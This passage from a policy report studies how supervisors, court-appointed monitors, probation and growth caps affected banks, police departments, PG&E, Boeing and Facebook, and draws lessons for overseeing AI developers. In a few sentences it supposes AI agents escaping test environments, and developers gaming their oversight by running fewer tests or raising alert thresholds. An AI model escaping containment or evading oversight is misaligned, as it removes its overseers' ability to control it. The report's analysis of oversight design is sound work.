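The Gujarat experiments added or improved checks, whereas an office move in the United States in 1983 accidentally removed them. Regional offices at that time supervised savings and loan associations, banks that mostly made home loans. The office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas that September, on short notice and with meager relocation packages. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them.

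*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses the move as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group much as a researcher might. The official reason for the move was Dallas's better air connections, and the banks' financial condition had nothing to do with it. The banks in the study also stayed under the same federal rules as similar banks elsewhere. If they began taking more risk than those banks, the loss of supervision was a likely cause.

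Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk by the share of a bank's assets in commercial property, land development and similar investments, which savings banks had only recently won permission to make on a large scale. Their estimate compares two changes:

Effect = (share after the move − share before it, in the Dallas district) − (share after − share before, in other districts).

The subtraction removes any trend that affected savings banks nationwide. The method still assumes that, if the office had not relocated, banks in the Dallas district would have followed the same path as the others. The two groups had moved in parallel during the year before the relocation.

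The share of risky investments rose by an average of about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district, and the gap was above 7 points by the end of 1985. Banks there also grew 15% to 21% faster. These changes were large for banks with very little capital to absorb losses. In early 1986, regulators borrowed about 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive checks, and the district's extra risk-taking stopped growing when they arrived.

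Oil was important to parts of the district, and its falling price in those years might have affected the banks' lending regardless of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, which had a different supervisory office and similarly little oil, and still found more risk-taking in Arkansas. They found no comparable increase among ordinary commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had different supervisors who hadn't quit.

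The banks' reported capital, the cushion that protects depositors from losses, rose slightly relative to their assets compared with banks elsewhere. But they had filled it out with weak items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and their solid capital fell by about one percentage point of assets. This is close to what Krawiec would predict, because the figure that outsiders could easily check improved while the banks became more dangerous.

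The extra risk seems to have led to more failures later. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional bank failures to the lapse and estimate that they cost the federal insurance fund about $5.4 billion, though they call part of that calculation naive. Insolvent banks in the district also stayed open longer, which made their failures more expensive.

The banks had two kinds of government visitor. Examiners went through a bank's accounts looking for technical violations and had no authority to judge whether its loans were any good. Supervisors could judge the loans and the managers, and could press a bank's directors to make changes. The sudden resignations were among the supervisors, but the move also disrupted the examiners' work, and the number of examinations per bank fell by 28%. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*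 (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), attributes the increase in risk taking to the loss of both supervision and examination. A monitor whose mandate is limited to records and policies, as Boeing's would have been, has a job more like the examiner's.

Like AI developers today, savings banks in 1983 had just gained access to profitable activities that few of their managers understood. But their supervisors were permanent officials who could demand changes, whereas a monitor usually stays a few years and makes recommendations. The study is therefore better evidence for a standing regulator than for a monitor appointed after a violation.

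Evidence from larger banks suggests that close supervision need not slow companies down, though they often object that it will. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks that received extra attention because they ranked among the largest in their supervisory district with similar banks that ranked lower. The banks with more supervision held less risky loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. It is much less clear whether this would hold for an AI developer, which could lose its lead over a competitor if it were delayed by a few months.

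### Police departments under federal orders

Police reform offers evidence about court orders. The US Justice Department can investigate a police department it suspects of a pattern of misconduct, such as excessive force. It may then drop the matter, send a letter recommending changes that the police are free to ignore, or negotiate a consent decree. Judges often, but not always, appoint a team of monitors to oversee a decree, so researchers can compare decrees with and without monitors.

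Goh (2020) studied killings by police in more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had been under some form of federal intervention. Because official counts miss about half of these deaths, she used an independent database built from public records, news reports and information from volunteers. Deaths fell by 29% under decrees overseen by court-appointed monitors but did not change significantly under decrees without monitors.

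This is the most direct evidence that a monitor makes a court order more effective, but it comes from few cases. The 36 departments had undergone different kinds of intervention, so each comparison uses only some of them. Judges also didn't appoint monitors at random. They may have appointed them more often in cities whose leaders had already accepted the need to change, where deaths might have fallen more anyway.

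Goh also found that deaths rose by 85% in departments that received only a letter. She suggests that officers may have seen the letter as a mild punishment and concluded that they could carry on as before, but she acknowledges that the reason is unknown. A few unusually bad years could also have a large effect on such a small group.

Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, studied lawsuits in 23 places where the Justice Department had intervened and concluded that intervention may be associated with "modest reductions" in the risk of civil rights suits. A news account quoted by Improving Police (2017), a blog about police reform, put the largest average reduction at 36%. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct because their number also depends on whether victims find lawyers and expect to win. A decree could encourage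 people to sue by drawing attention to abuses, in which case the study would understate the improvement.

A third study, *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020), found that federal and state investigations of police departments can increase crime. Homicides and total crime rose after every investigation that followed a widely shared incident of deadly force. Devi and Fryer estimated that these investigations caused almost 900 additional homicides and almost 34,000 additional felonies. Homicides and total crime fell on average after investigations that did not follow such an incident.

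Their leading explanation for the rise in crime is that the police suddenly did less. In Chicago, encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after officials announced the investigation. Encounters fell by 54% in Riverside, California, and activity that officers initiated themselves fell by 46% in St. Louis. Devi and Fryer also considered stricter consent decrees and a loss of public trust, but neither fitted the data. The effects of the investigation are hard to separate from those of public anger over the incident that prompted it, since both came at nearly the same time. Either may have led officers to do less, out of low morale or fear of blame.

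The three studies can all be right, because they measured different things. Goh and Powell's team counted harm connected with the police, while Devi and Fryer counted crime in the city. An officer who stops fewer people will probably shoot fewer people and attract fewer lawsuits, but may also deter fewer crimes. A fall in police killings could therefore mean that officers used force more carefully or did less police work. If a department goes from ten deaths in 100,000 encounters one year to five in 50,000 the next, deaths have halved but the risk per encounter is unchanged.

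The same ambiguity would affect any count of incidents at an AI developer. If a lab under an order reported half as many escapes by its agents, it might have built better test environments, or it might have run half as many tests. Running fewer tests could still make people safer if the lab had given up dangerous experiments, but it would make them less safe if the lab had cut back on tests that reveal dangerous behavior. To interpret the count, a monitor would need to know how many tests the lab ran and of what kind.

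The studies also covered different stages of the process. Devi and Fryer studied investigations, which begin before any decree exists and may not lead to one. Goh found that deaths fell 27% after investigations, nearly as much as under decrees with monitors. Some of the apparent effect of an order may therefore come from the scrutiny before it. An AI developer might likewise change its practices when a state sues, long before a judge rules.

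### After the order ends

There is less evidence on whether improvements last. In *Improving Police*, the reduction in lawsuits usually occurred while a decree was in force. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *John L. Worrall*, a profile of one of the study's authors, the protection may not last in the long term. Goh notes that some researchers have found decrees effective in getting departments to make the required reforms, while others doubt that the reforms last after a decree ends.

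The savings banks' caution also seems to have depended on supervision. They took more risk when their supervisors left, and the extra risk stopped growing when supervisors returned. If years of supervision had taught the managers to be cautious for their own reasons, they should have changed more slowly. The theory of fines predicts that any organization will behave this way if it still gains from the violation.

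A decree could have a more lasting effect if it changed who makes decisions or what information they see. Police decrees routinely cover recruitment, training, discipline and record-keeping, and some of those changes might outlast the judge's involvement. But these decrees take a long time. The one over the Los Angeles police lasted from 2001 to 2013. An AI developer would go through many generations of models in twelve years, and a safeguard written for the first might be useless well before the decree ended.

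Some orders end before anyone can learn whether they work. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop agreements that were meant to become consent decrees over the police in Minneapolis and Louisville. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organization, reported that the department justified the move by saying its predecessors' findings were flawed and calling such decrees expensive micromanagement. The cases ended because the government changed its position, so they provide no evidence about whether the decrees would have reduced misconduct.

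### Why monitored companies can look worse

Studies of corporate monitors can make a useful monitor look harmful, because prosecutors tend to assign monitors to the companies most likely to break the law again. The Gujarat experiments avoided this problem, which statisticians call selection.

Suppose 100 companies settle with prosecutors, who impose monitors on the 20 worst. Without monitors, 40% of those 20 would commit another violation within five years, compared with 10% of the other 80. If monitors cut the rate among the worst companies to 20%, they would prevent violations at four companies, but the companies with monitors would still break the law twice as often as those without.

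Comparing the same company before and after a monitor arrives often overstates the monitor's effect, because authorities usually step in after an unusually bad period. If a company averages two serious incidents a year but had five in the year that led prosecutors to act, it will probably have fewer the next year even if nothing changes. It may also have paid a fine, dismissed the managers responsible and rewritten its procedures before the monitor started work. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole improvement to the monitor.

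A monitor can also raise the number of recorded violations by detecting more of them. If a company commits ten violations a year and outsiders detect 10% of them, the public record shows one. If a monitor raises detection to 40% and the company doesn't change, the record shows four. In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution under the new rules, so a researcher with only their reports might have thought the plants had become dirtier. This is one reason the engineers' independent readings were so valuable.

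The direct evidence on corporate monitors is weaker than the evidence on pollution auditors. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its deferred prosecution and nonprosecution agreements worked. The legal scholars Cristie Ford and David Hess interviewed people involved in monitorships. Such interviews can show how monitors work and what gets in their way, but interviewees can't know what the company would have done without a monitor.

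A convincing study needs a reason for the monitor's presence or absence that has little to do with how badly the company behaved. A lottery provided one in Gujarat, and an office move did in Dallas. Changes in Justice Department policy might provide another, since some companies that would have received a monitor before Galeotti's 2025 memorandum now won't. Researchers could compare companies that settled before and after the memorandum, although the more lenient policy may change which companies settle. Decisions to release companies such as Glencore early would be less useful, because prosecutors may release the companies that have improved most.

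Restricting orders to the worst cases would make their effects harder to measure. Galeotti's policy moves toward this restriction. PORAC's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), a report by an association of California police officers, recommends consent decrees only in extreme cases, where a department can't or won't improve by itself. The association has an obvious interest in fewer decrees, but its case for saving expensive supervision for the departments that need it most is reasonable. Following its recommendation, however, would leave researchers with even fewer similar departments without a decree to use for comparison.

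For AI, the small number of companies is a bigger problem. Goh had 36 departments with some federal intervention and still ended up with small groups, and only a handful of developers train the most capable models. Even if several of them got monitors, researchers could not separate the monitors' effect from everything else that changed in the industry that year. They would learn more from repeated tests inside one company. Starting on arrival, a monitor could trigger realistic false alarms at random times and record how often staff stopped the run. Someone else could repeat the test a year after the monitor left.

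## Case histories from aviation, energy and banking

Statistics can't show how an order affects a handful of very large companies, but detailed case histories can show which decisions changed. Three American cases are especially well documented. A judge supervised Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility; prosecutors supervised Boeing; and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks.

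### Pacific Gas and Electric

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and it began five years of criminal probation in January 2017, according to Dalton's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022). A monitor reported on the company to William Alsup, the federal judge overseeing the probation.

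The crime involved gas, but PG&E's power lines soon proved to be the bigger danger. California law requires utilities to keep trees away from their lines, and PG&E had neglected this work for decades. Trees and branches fell on the lines and started fires. According to Alsup's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), PG&E started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, which killed 113 people and burned 23,956 structures. (KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* puts the deaths at 111.) The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter for one of the fires, the Camp Fire of 2018.

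Alsup could add probation conditions as new problems appeared. PG&E left nearly all of its tree inspections to contractors. The monitor criticized their work as sloppy, and PG&E blamed them in court when a tree they had missed started a fire. Alsup eventually required the company to hire and train at least 30 inspectors of its own. When the probation ended, he wrote that he regretted not requiring more.

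Turning off power lines before windstorms seems to have helped most, though Alsup decided not to order it. After PG&E's lines caused 17 fires in 2017, he proposed requiring the company to do this for any line with dangerous trees nearby. PG&E fought the idea, partly because its customers depended on electricity, and Alsup reluctantly settled for urging it. The company then adopted a shutoff program on its own. In 2019, the program's first year, storms brought down hundreds of trees and branches on lines that PG&E had turned off. Its local distribution lines started no fires that year, although a high-voltage transmission line started a very large one.

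After customers complained about the outages, PG&E loosened its criteria for shutting off power and left more lines on. The company didn't need Alsup's permission because he had never ordered the program, and he found out about the change later. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

The Dixie Fire of July 2021 shows how little PG&E's response to a warning had changed after more than four years of supervision. At dawn, PG&E learned that a dam and a road tunnel had lost power. The line to them served only one other customer, a railroad whose signals had backup batteries. PG&E knew that a tree might have fallen on the line and be resting against a live wire, where it could slowly heat up and catch fire. The outage could also have had a harmless cause, such as a large bird touching two wires.

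PG&E could have turned off the line without inconveniencing anyone, so even a small chance of a fire would have justified doing so. It left the power on while a worker looked for the problem. He reached the spot at 4:40 p.m. and found a tree burning on the line. The fire became the second largest in California's history. Alsup concluded that PG&E "simply preferred to leave the power on" until it knew of a fire or an imminent danger.

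An engineer who sees an ambiguous alert during a training run faces a similar choice, except that stopping the run usually has a downside. PG&E responded by taking part of the decision away from its staff. While the fire was still burning, it announced that it would adjust equipment in high-risk districts to cut the power faster when sensors detected a disturbance. Alsup thought this setting would have prevented the fire and asked why the company hadn't used it earlier.

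PG&E's probation ended in January 2022. Alsup wrote that he "must acknowledge failure" and estimated that the company was still at least seven years from catching up on its tree work. ABC10 reported that prosecutors had declined his invitation to seek an extension. The law probably capped probation at five years anyway. Dalton notes that PG&E still received a state safety certificate because it had met the statutory requirements.

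PG&E might have started even more fires without the probation. The company blamed drought, bark beetles and global warming. Alsup accepted that these had made the fires worse, but pointed out that they were reasons to clear trees faster.

### Boeing

Boeing's violation began with its commercial goal of keeping pilot training for the new 737 MAX short. Airlines that already flew the older 737 would save a great deal of money if their pilots could train for the MAX in a few hours on a tablet instead of in a simulator. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots needed, and it relied on Boeing's technical pilots for information.

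Boeing later admitted that two of these pilots had deceived the group about MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. The pilots concealed that engineers had expanded MCAS to work at low speeds. One of them had written earlier that if the plane lost its light training requirement, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders", according to a statement of facts in Boeing's *Form 8-K* (2025). A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

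In January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to maintain a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Prosecutors didn't require a monitor because they judged that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior managers hadn't taken part.

The company changed how it dealt with regulators. It had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020, and it now trained employees to be open with the FAA and coordinated the information they gave the agency. These measures directly addressed the original deception, but prosecutors later found that the compliance program hadn't extended far enough into the factories.

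On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Federal investigators found that workers had opened the panel at the factory without recording it, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. In May, prosecutors said that Boeing had breached the agreement.

Their reasons concerned the compliance program rather than the panel, but described the same kind of problem. Employees repeatedly failed to record parts they had removed, so Boeing couldn't be sure that someone had reinstalled and inspected them. The company's own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 also found that workers were doing assembly steps out of order, which risked letting an unsafe plane leave the factory. Senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving, and the compliance department took no part in those assessments.

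According to prosecutors, Boeing also received hundreds of internal reports that workers were improperly stamping records to show they had finished a job. It responded with training and company-wide messages, but didn't do enough to test whether they worked. In 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its South Carolina plant, where the employees involved hadn't understood the policy. Boeing agreed only that this account represented the prosecutors' views.

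Krawiec's theory predicts that training will improve more easily than conduct, and the stamping problem fits that prediction. But Boeing may have cared more about preventing a repeat of the last violation than about fooling anyone. A monitor could have made the same mistake by concentrating on how employees spoke to the FAA. A monitor who spent time in the factories might have noticed the false records, even with a mandate limited to fraud.

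Boeing's board changed during the same period because shareholders had sued its directors in Delaware. They alleged that, before the crashes, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2021 the judge let their main claim go forward, and the directors settled that November for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and to keep at least three directors with safety experience. It also agreed to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and to create an ombudsperson for employees who do safety work on the FAA's behalf.

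These changes went further than most board mandates because they addressed both the board's expertise and its sources of information. Yet the factory problems continued while Boeing was making the changes. It isn't publicly known whether the new directors received the safety assessments or how they responded if they did. An expert panel also criticized Boeing's safety culture in 2024, so adding qualified directors had evidently not been enough.

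The finding of a breach led to a plea deal with Boeing in July 2024. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December because it gave the court a small role in the monitorship and included a clause about diversity in choosing the monitor. Prosecutors responded in May 2025 with a nonprosecution agreement, which meant no conviction and no monitor. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Spending since July 2024 counts toward the $455 million.

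The agreement replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant, whom Boeing proposes and prosecutors approve. The consultant helps Boeing review its program, reports to prosecutors within a year and again near the end of the agreement, and may tell them about misconduct at any time. Boeing decides whether to follow the consultant's recommendations, though it must explain any refusal to prosecutors. The plea deal's ban on reviewing engineering decisions also applies to the consultant.

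Prosecutors defended the agreement as a way to get immediate benefits without the risk of a trial, ch-aviation (2025) reported. They also made it very hard for Judge O'Connor to interfere, because their promise not to prosecute would still bind them if he refused to dismiss the charge. He dismissed it in November 2025, although he disagreed that doing so served the public. This is close to the situation Arlen warned about.

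The two-year term began when Boeing hired the consultant, so it should last until at least the middle of 2027 unless prosecutors end it early. It is too soon to know whether the consultant has changed anything. Separately, the FAA had already limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month after the panel blew off, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

### Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve had used a similar limit against Wells Fargo six years earlier. The bank had opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2011 and 2015, according to WBK's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. Authorities fined it $185 million in 2016, and more abuses came to light afterward. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth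 without managing its risks and that weak controls had kept the board from learning of serious problems.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The limit applied to the bank's average assets over two quarters, so the bank could exceed it briefly. It could also keep taking deposits and making loans, as long as that average stayed within the limit.

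To have the cap removed, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, and put them into practice. It then had to pass a review by outside experts whom the Federal Reserve also had to accept. The order set a deadline of September 30, 2018 for this review. A second outside review would check whether the improvements worked and would last, but the cap could end before then.

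Under the plans, compliance and operational risk staff had to report separately to the chief risk officer and to the board or one of its committees, and directors had to receive enough information to judge whether those staff were effective. The bank also had to link pay to risk. Once the Federal Reserve approved the plans, the bank couldn't amend them without its written permission.

The Federal Reserve also announced that Wells Fargo would replace four directors that year. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the order itself didn't require this, and ThinkAdvisor (2018) reported that three of the departing directors already planned to retire. The bank had elected six new independent directors the year before. To credit the later reforms to the removal of directors, one would need to separate the effect of these four departures from that of changes already under way.

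Some business decisions changed immediately. *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo*, in the Lincoln Daily News, reported that the bank planned to cut deposits from financial institutions and low-yielding trading assets to make room for its core business. There is less public evidence about whether decisions on risk changed. The published orders describe plans, reviews and reporting lines, but don't name a product or sales target that the new controls stopped.

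The Federal Reserve removed Wells Fargo's growth cap in June 2025, after studying the outside reviews and completing its own assessment. RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes a statement in which Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited management, the board and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable". The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second review. Wells Fargo had once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. By March 2026 it had no public consent orders outstanding, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

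Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted that the bank had reformed and had urged the Federal Reserve to keep the cap, citing five violations of anti-money-laundering rules in ten years. The improvement also can't be credited to the cap alone, because other regulators had imposed their own orders. An order from the OCC (2018), the federal supervisor of national banks, covered the bank's compliance from April of that year.

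### How a growth limit gives directors a reason to finish

A fine costs a company the same amount whether it finishes its reforms next year or never. A growth limit becomes more expensive for as long as it lasts:

Total cost = profit lost per month × months until the authority lifts the limit.

Directors can therefore save the company money by finishing sooner. Extra staff and better systems that would end the limit six months early are worth the money if they cost less than six months of lost profit. The pressure also doesn't depend on anyone catching a new violation, because the company is already losing profit.

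Under an ordinary consent decree, the authority has to prove that the company fell short, and delay usually helps the company. With a growth limit, delay hurts the company because it loses money until it shows that it has improved.

The cap gave Wells Fargo only a weak incentive at first. Its chief executive estimated that the cap would reduce 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, or about $30 million a month. The annual loss would be less than 2% of the previous year's profit. Banking Dive reported that executives expected the cap to be lifted by the end of the year. By 2020, one estimate of the lost profit was $4 billion. By early 2025, one measure put it at more than $36 billion, according to Levitt in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast the bank would have grown, but the last one implies an average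 loss of roughly $430 million a month over seven years.

Suppose the bank could have spent an extra $1 billion to finish six months earlier. At $30 million a month, it would have saved only $180 million, far less than it spent. At $430 million a month, it would have saved about $2.6 billion. Directors who expected the restriction to be short and cheap therefore had much less reason to hurry than directors who saw that it might last for years.

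A growth limit also reduces how much managers can profit from weak controls. The Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that put growth first, and a manager gains less from careless growth if the bank as a whole isn't allowed to grow. Shareholders bear the loss too, so they have a reason to press directors or replace them.

The cost of an asset cap can be hard to predict. When the pandemic began and interest rates fell in 2020, Wells Fargo couldn't expand its lending to make up for the lower rates. Its finance chief estimated that this accounted for about half of an 18% fall in interest income, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*. But Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*, published more than five years after the Fed imposed the cap, reports that the bank's new chief executive said it wasn't a material limitation at the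 time because loan demand was weak. An asset cap gives a company little reason to change when it doesn't currently want to grow.

Wells Fargo doesn't seem to have responded to the limit on its size by choosing riskier loans, though a bank could. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025) found that the bank's risk relative to its assets lagged behind that of other large banks, whose assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%. An AI developer might have more room to work around a limit. If an authority limited the size of its training runs, the closest equivalent of an asset cap, the developer could put more effort into making smaller models more capable.

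The biggest danger is that a company will comply only on paper, because a growth limit gives it more reason to pass the review whether or not its safeguards work. Wells Fargo had to convince outside experts and Federal Reserve supervisors, who had years of experience with banks. No American agency has comparable experience with the training of AI models.

A company may be unable to reform quickly even when it has a strong incentive. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, argued that some banks are too big to manage, so their controls fail often even under good managers (Hsu 2023). According to the ABA Banking Journal's summary of the OCC's procedure, the agency first notifies a bank of a weakness, then issues a public order, then restricts the bank's business. If all of these fail, it tries to break up the bank. Alsup reached a similar view of PG&E and came to fear that California should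 split the company into at least two, with one utility serving the areas of highest fire risk.

### Skill, power to stop work and the cost of delay

Three cases can't prove that growth limits work and monitors don't. Only Wells Fargo faced a growth limit from the start, and the regulator that imposed it also judged the result. Alsup judged PG&E by fires and deaths, while the Federal Reserve judged Wells Fargo by whether it had effective plans and controls. PG&E could look successful by a standard closer to the Federal Reserve's, since it left probation and received its safety certificate.

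These companies are well documented partly because their violations were so serious. A monitor who quietly prevented a disaster would leave much less to write about. The cases also differ in industry, management, outside supervision and luck. They are therefore more useful for understanding how a particular arrangement can fail than for estimating how often it does.

The supervisors of the three companies had very different technical skills. Boeing's consultant must have expertise in fraud law and compliance programs, but the agreement doesn't require any knowledge of aviation. The Federal Reserve had permanent staff who understood banking. PG&E's monitor identified poor tree work, and Alsup learned enough about power lines to reconstruct the Dixie Fire in detail, but their technical understanding wasn't enough to stop PG&E from causing more fires.

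Neither Alsup nor the monitor could turn off a power line on the morning of the Dixie Fire, and neither knew of a reason to. Alsup could have ordered shutoffs in advance, but he hesitated to overrule a utility on electricity supply. A judge supervising an AI developer might be just as reluctant to stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At Boeing, the consultant can't stop production, which only the FAA could restrict. The Federal Reserve could cap Wells Fargo's growth, but the cap didn't block any particular sale or loan.

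PG&E and Wells Fargo also differed in who controlled changes to their safeguards. PG&E relaxed its shutoff rules after customers complained, whereas Wells Fargo needed permission to change its plans. An AI developer under commercial pressure could similarly raise the threshold at which an alert stops a run. An order could let engineers lower the threshold freely but require the monitor's approval to raise it.

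Delay was expensive for Wells Fargo and much less so for PG&E and Boeing. In 2019 Alsup barred PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with the tree-clearing rules. Like a growth limit, the ban made shareholders wait, but PG&E was already in bankruptcy and had suspended its dividend, so the ban cost it little. Its probation also had a fixed end date and expired with years of tree work unfinished. If Boeing falls short, prosecutors can extend its current agreement by at most a year, though they can also prosecute the company for a breach.

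An order that lasts until the safeguards pass a real test would keep a developer from waiting for the monitor to leave. But Wells Fargo expected its order to be lifted within a year, and it took more than seven. A frontier AI developer might not remain a serious competitor after that long, so the threat of such an order would be powerful, but a regulator might be afraid to impose one.

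## Case histories from technology companies under court and agency orders

Software companies resemble AI developers more closely than banks or utilities do, because they change their products constantly and can release a change to millions of people at once. American courts or the FTC have imposed orders on Facebook, Apple, Twitter and the AI company Rytr. Facebook's order is probably the closest existing model for supervising an AI developer's releases, since it combines a board mandate, an outside assessor and a review before each launch.

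### What Facebook agreed to

In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order by misleading users about who could see their data and by running an inadequate privacy program. The company settled by agreeing to pay $5 billion and follow new rules, which appear in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). The rules last for 20 years, or longer if the government sues over another violation.

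Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and must record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection. If the risk is material, as with a product for children, the company must also write a fuller statement that lists any safeguards it knew about but didn't adopt, with the reason for each. An investigator could then see that the company had turned down a cheap precaution because it would have delayed the launch, without having to infer the reason.

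Designated compliance officers run the program. A privacy committee of the board approves their appointment, and Facebook can remove them only if a majority of the committee agrees, so the chief executive alone can't dismiss an officer who holds up a project. The removal clause doesn't protect the officers' pay or budgets.

The privacy committee consists entirely of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, controlled most of the shareholder votes, so he could have removed members who displeased him. The order therefore requires a two-thirds vote to remove a member for doing the committee's work in good faith, which was more than he controlled, as the FTC (2019) noted. The rule doesn't cover re-election, so a member who angered Zuckerberg could still lose her seat at the next election. But the board couldn't nominate a replacement without the support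 of another committee of independent directors, which controls nominations to the board and appointments to the privacy committee.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. The FTC said a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. Arlen and Kahan favor this kind of specific duty for a named person. But Zuckerberg may rely on certifications from his staff and on summaries of the privacy reviews. If a subordinate wrongly assures him that a safeguard works, he can sign without lying. The duty therefore gives him more reason to collect written assurances than to look for problems.

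An outside assessor examines Facebook's whole privacy program. Facebook selects the firm, but the privacy committee and an FTC official must approve it, and the company needs the committee's consent to remove it. The assessor has to identify the evidence behind its findings and may not rely mainly on what managers say. It also meets with the committee every quarter without managers present.

The first assessment covers six months, and each later one covers two years. The assessor then has 60 days to finish, and the company has ten more days to send the result to the FTC. If a weakness appeared at the start of a two-year period, the FTC might not receive a formal assessment of it for about 26 months, although directors could hear about it within three months.

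### An assessor's warnings and a fight over who can act on them

In April 2020, the month the order was issued, Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) claimed that the agreement had already changed how the company built products. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the company's chief privacy officer for product told the FTC that a 230-page report by Protiviti, the consulting firm that Facebook hired as its assessor, confirmed a "watershed moment" and substantial investment in compliance. But Protiviti itself wrote in 2021 that the program still needed "substantial additional work" and more investment.

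In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had failed to establish an effective privacy program. The agency proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data and to restrict its use of facial recognition. It also proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps.

The evidence for these allegations is hard to judge from outside. Wilson Sonsini (2023), a law firm, found the public version so heavily redacted that it couldn't tell which weaknesses the assessor had identified. Meta replied that it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading program (Insurance Journal, 2023). The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on the two-year-old first assessment when another was probably due that summer. The FTC also cited its own staff's investigation.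 A company that constantly changes its products could call almost any assessment outdated by the time an authority acts on it.

More than three years later, Meta and the government are still arguing about who has the power to change the order. A federal judge entered the 2020 settlement, but the FTC issued the detailed rules as its own order. Meta went to court to stop the agency from reopening them, and a judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court revived it because of a provision in the settlement (MLex, *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived*, 2025). The government answers that Meta signed the settlement knowing that the FTC could modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). On November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer told a judge that only that judge's court had authority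 over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026).

Separately, in August 2026 a judge approved a consent decree between Meta and 29 states over alleged harm to children. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports that the decree specifies product features. For example, Meta must by default block teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m. and limit them to two hours a day. An auditor chosen jointly by Meta and the states will check the changes, but anyone with a test account could verify some of them.

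In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading users about privacy and other matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The penalty is five times the 2020 settlement and about five months of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta plans to appeal. If the penalty is upheld, it will be the kind of increase that Arlen and Kahan recommend when earlier fines were too low to deter.

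### How Apple narrowed its monitor's job

Facebook agreed to its assessor, but a court imposed a monitor on Apple after the company lost a trial in 2013. Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise e-book prices. She ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training and appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to evaluate them over a two-year term, Publishers Weekly reported. The governments that had sued Apple nominated him. Apple could object but couldn't propose anyone without their agreement.

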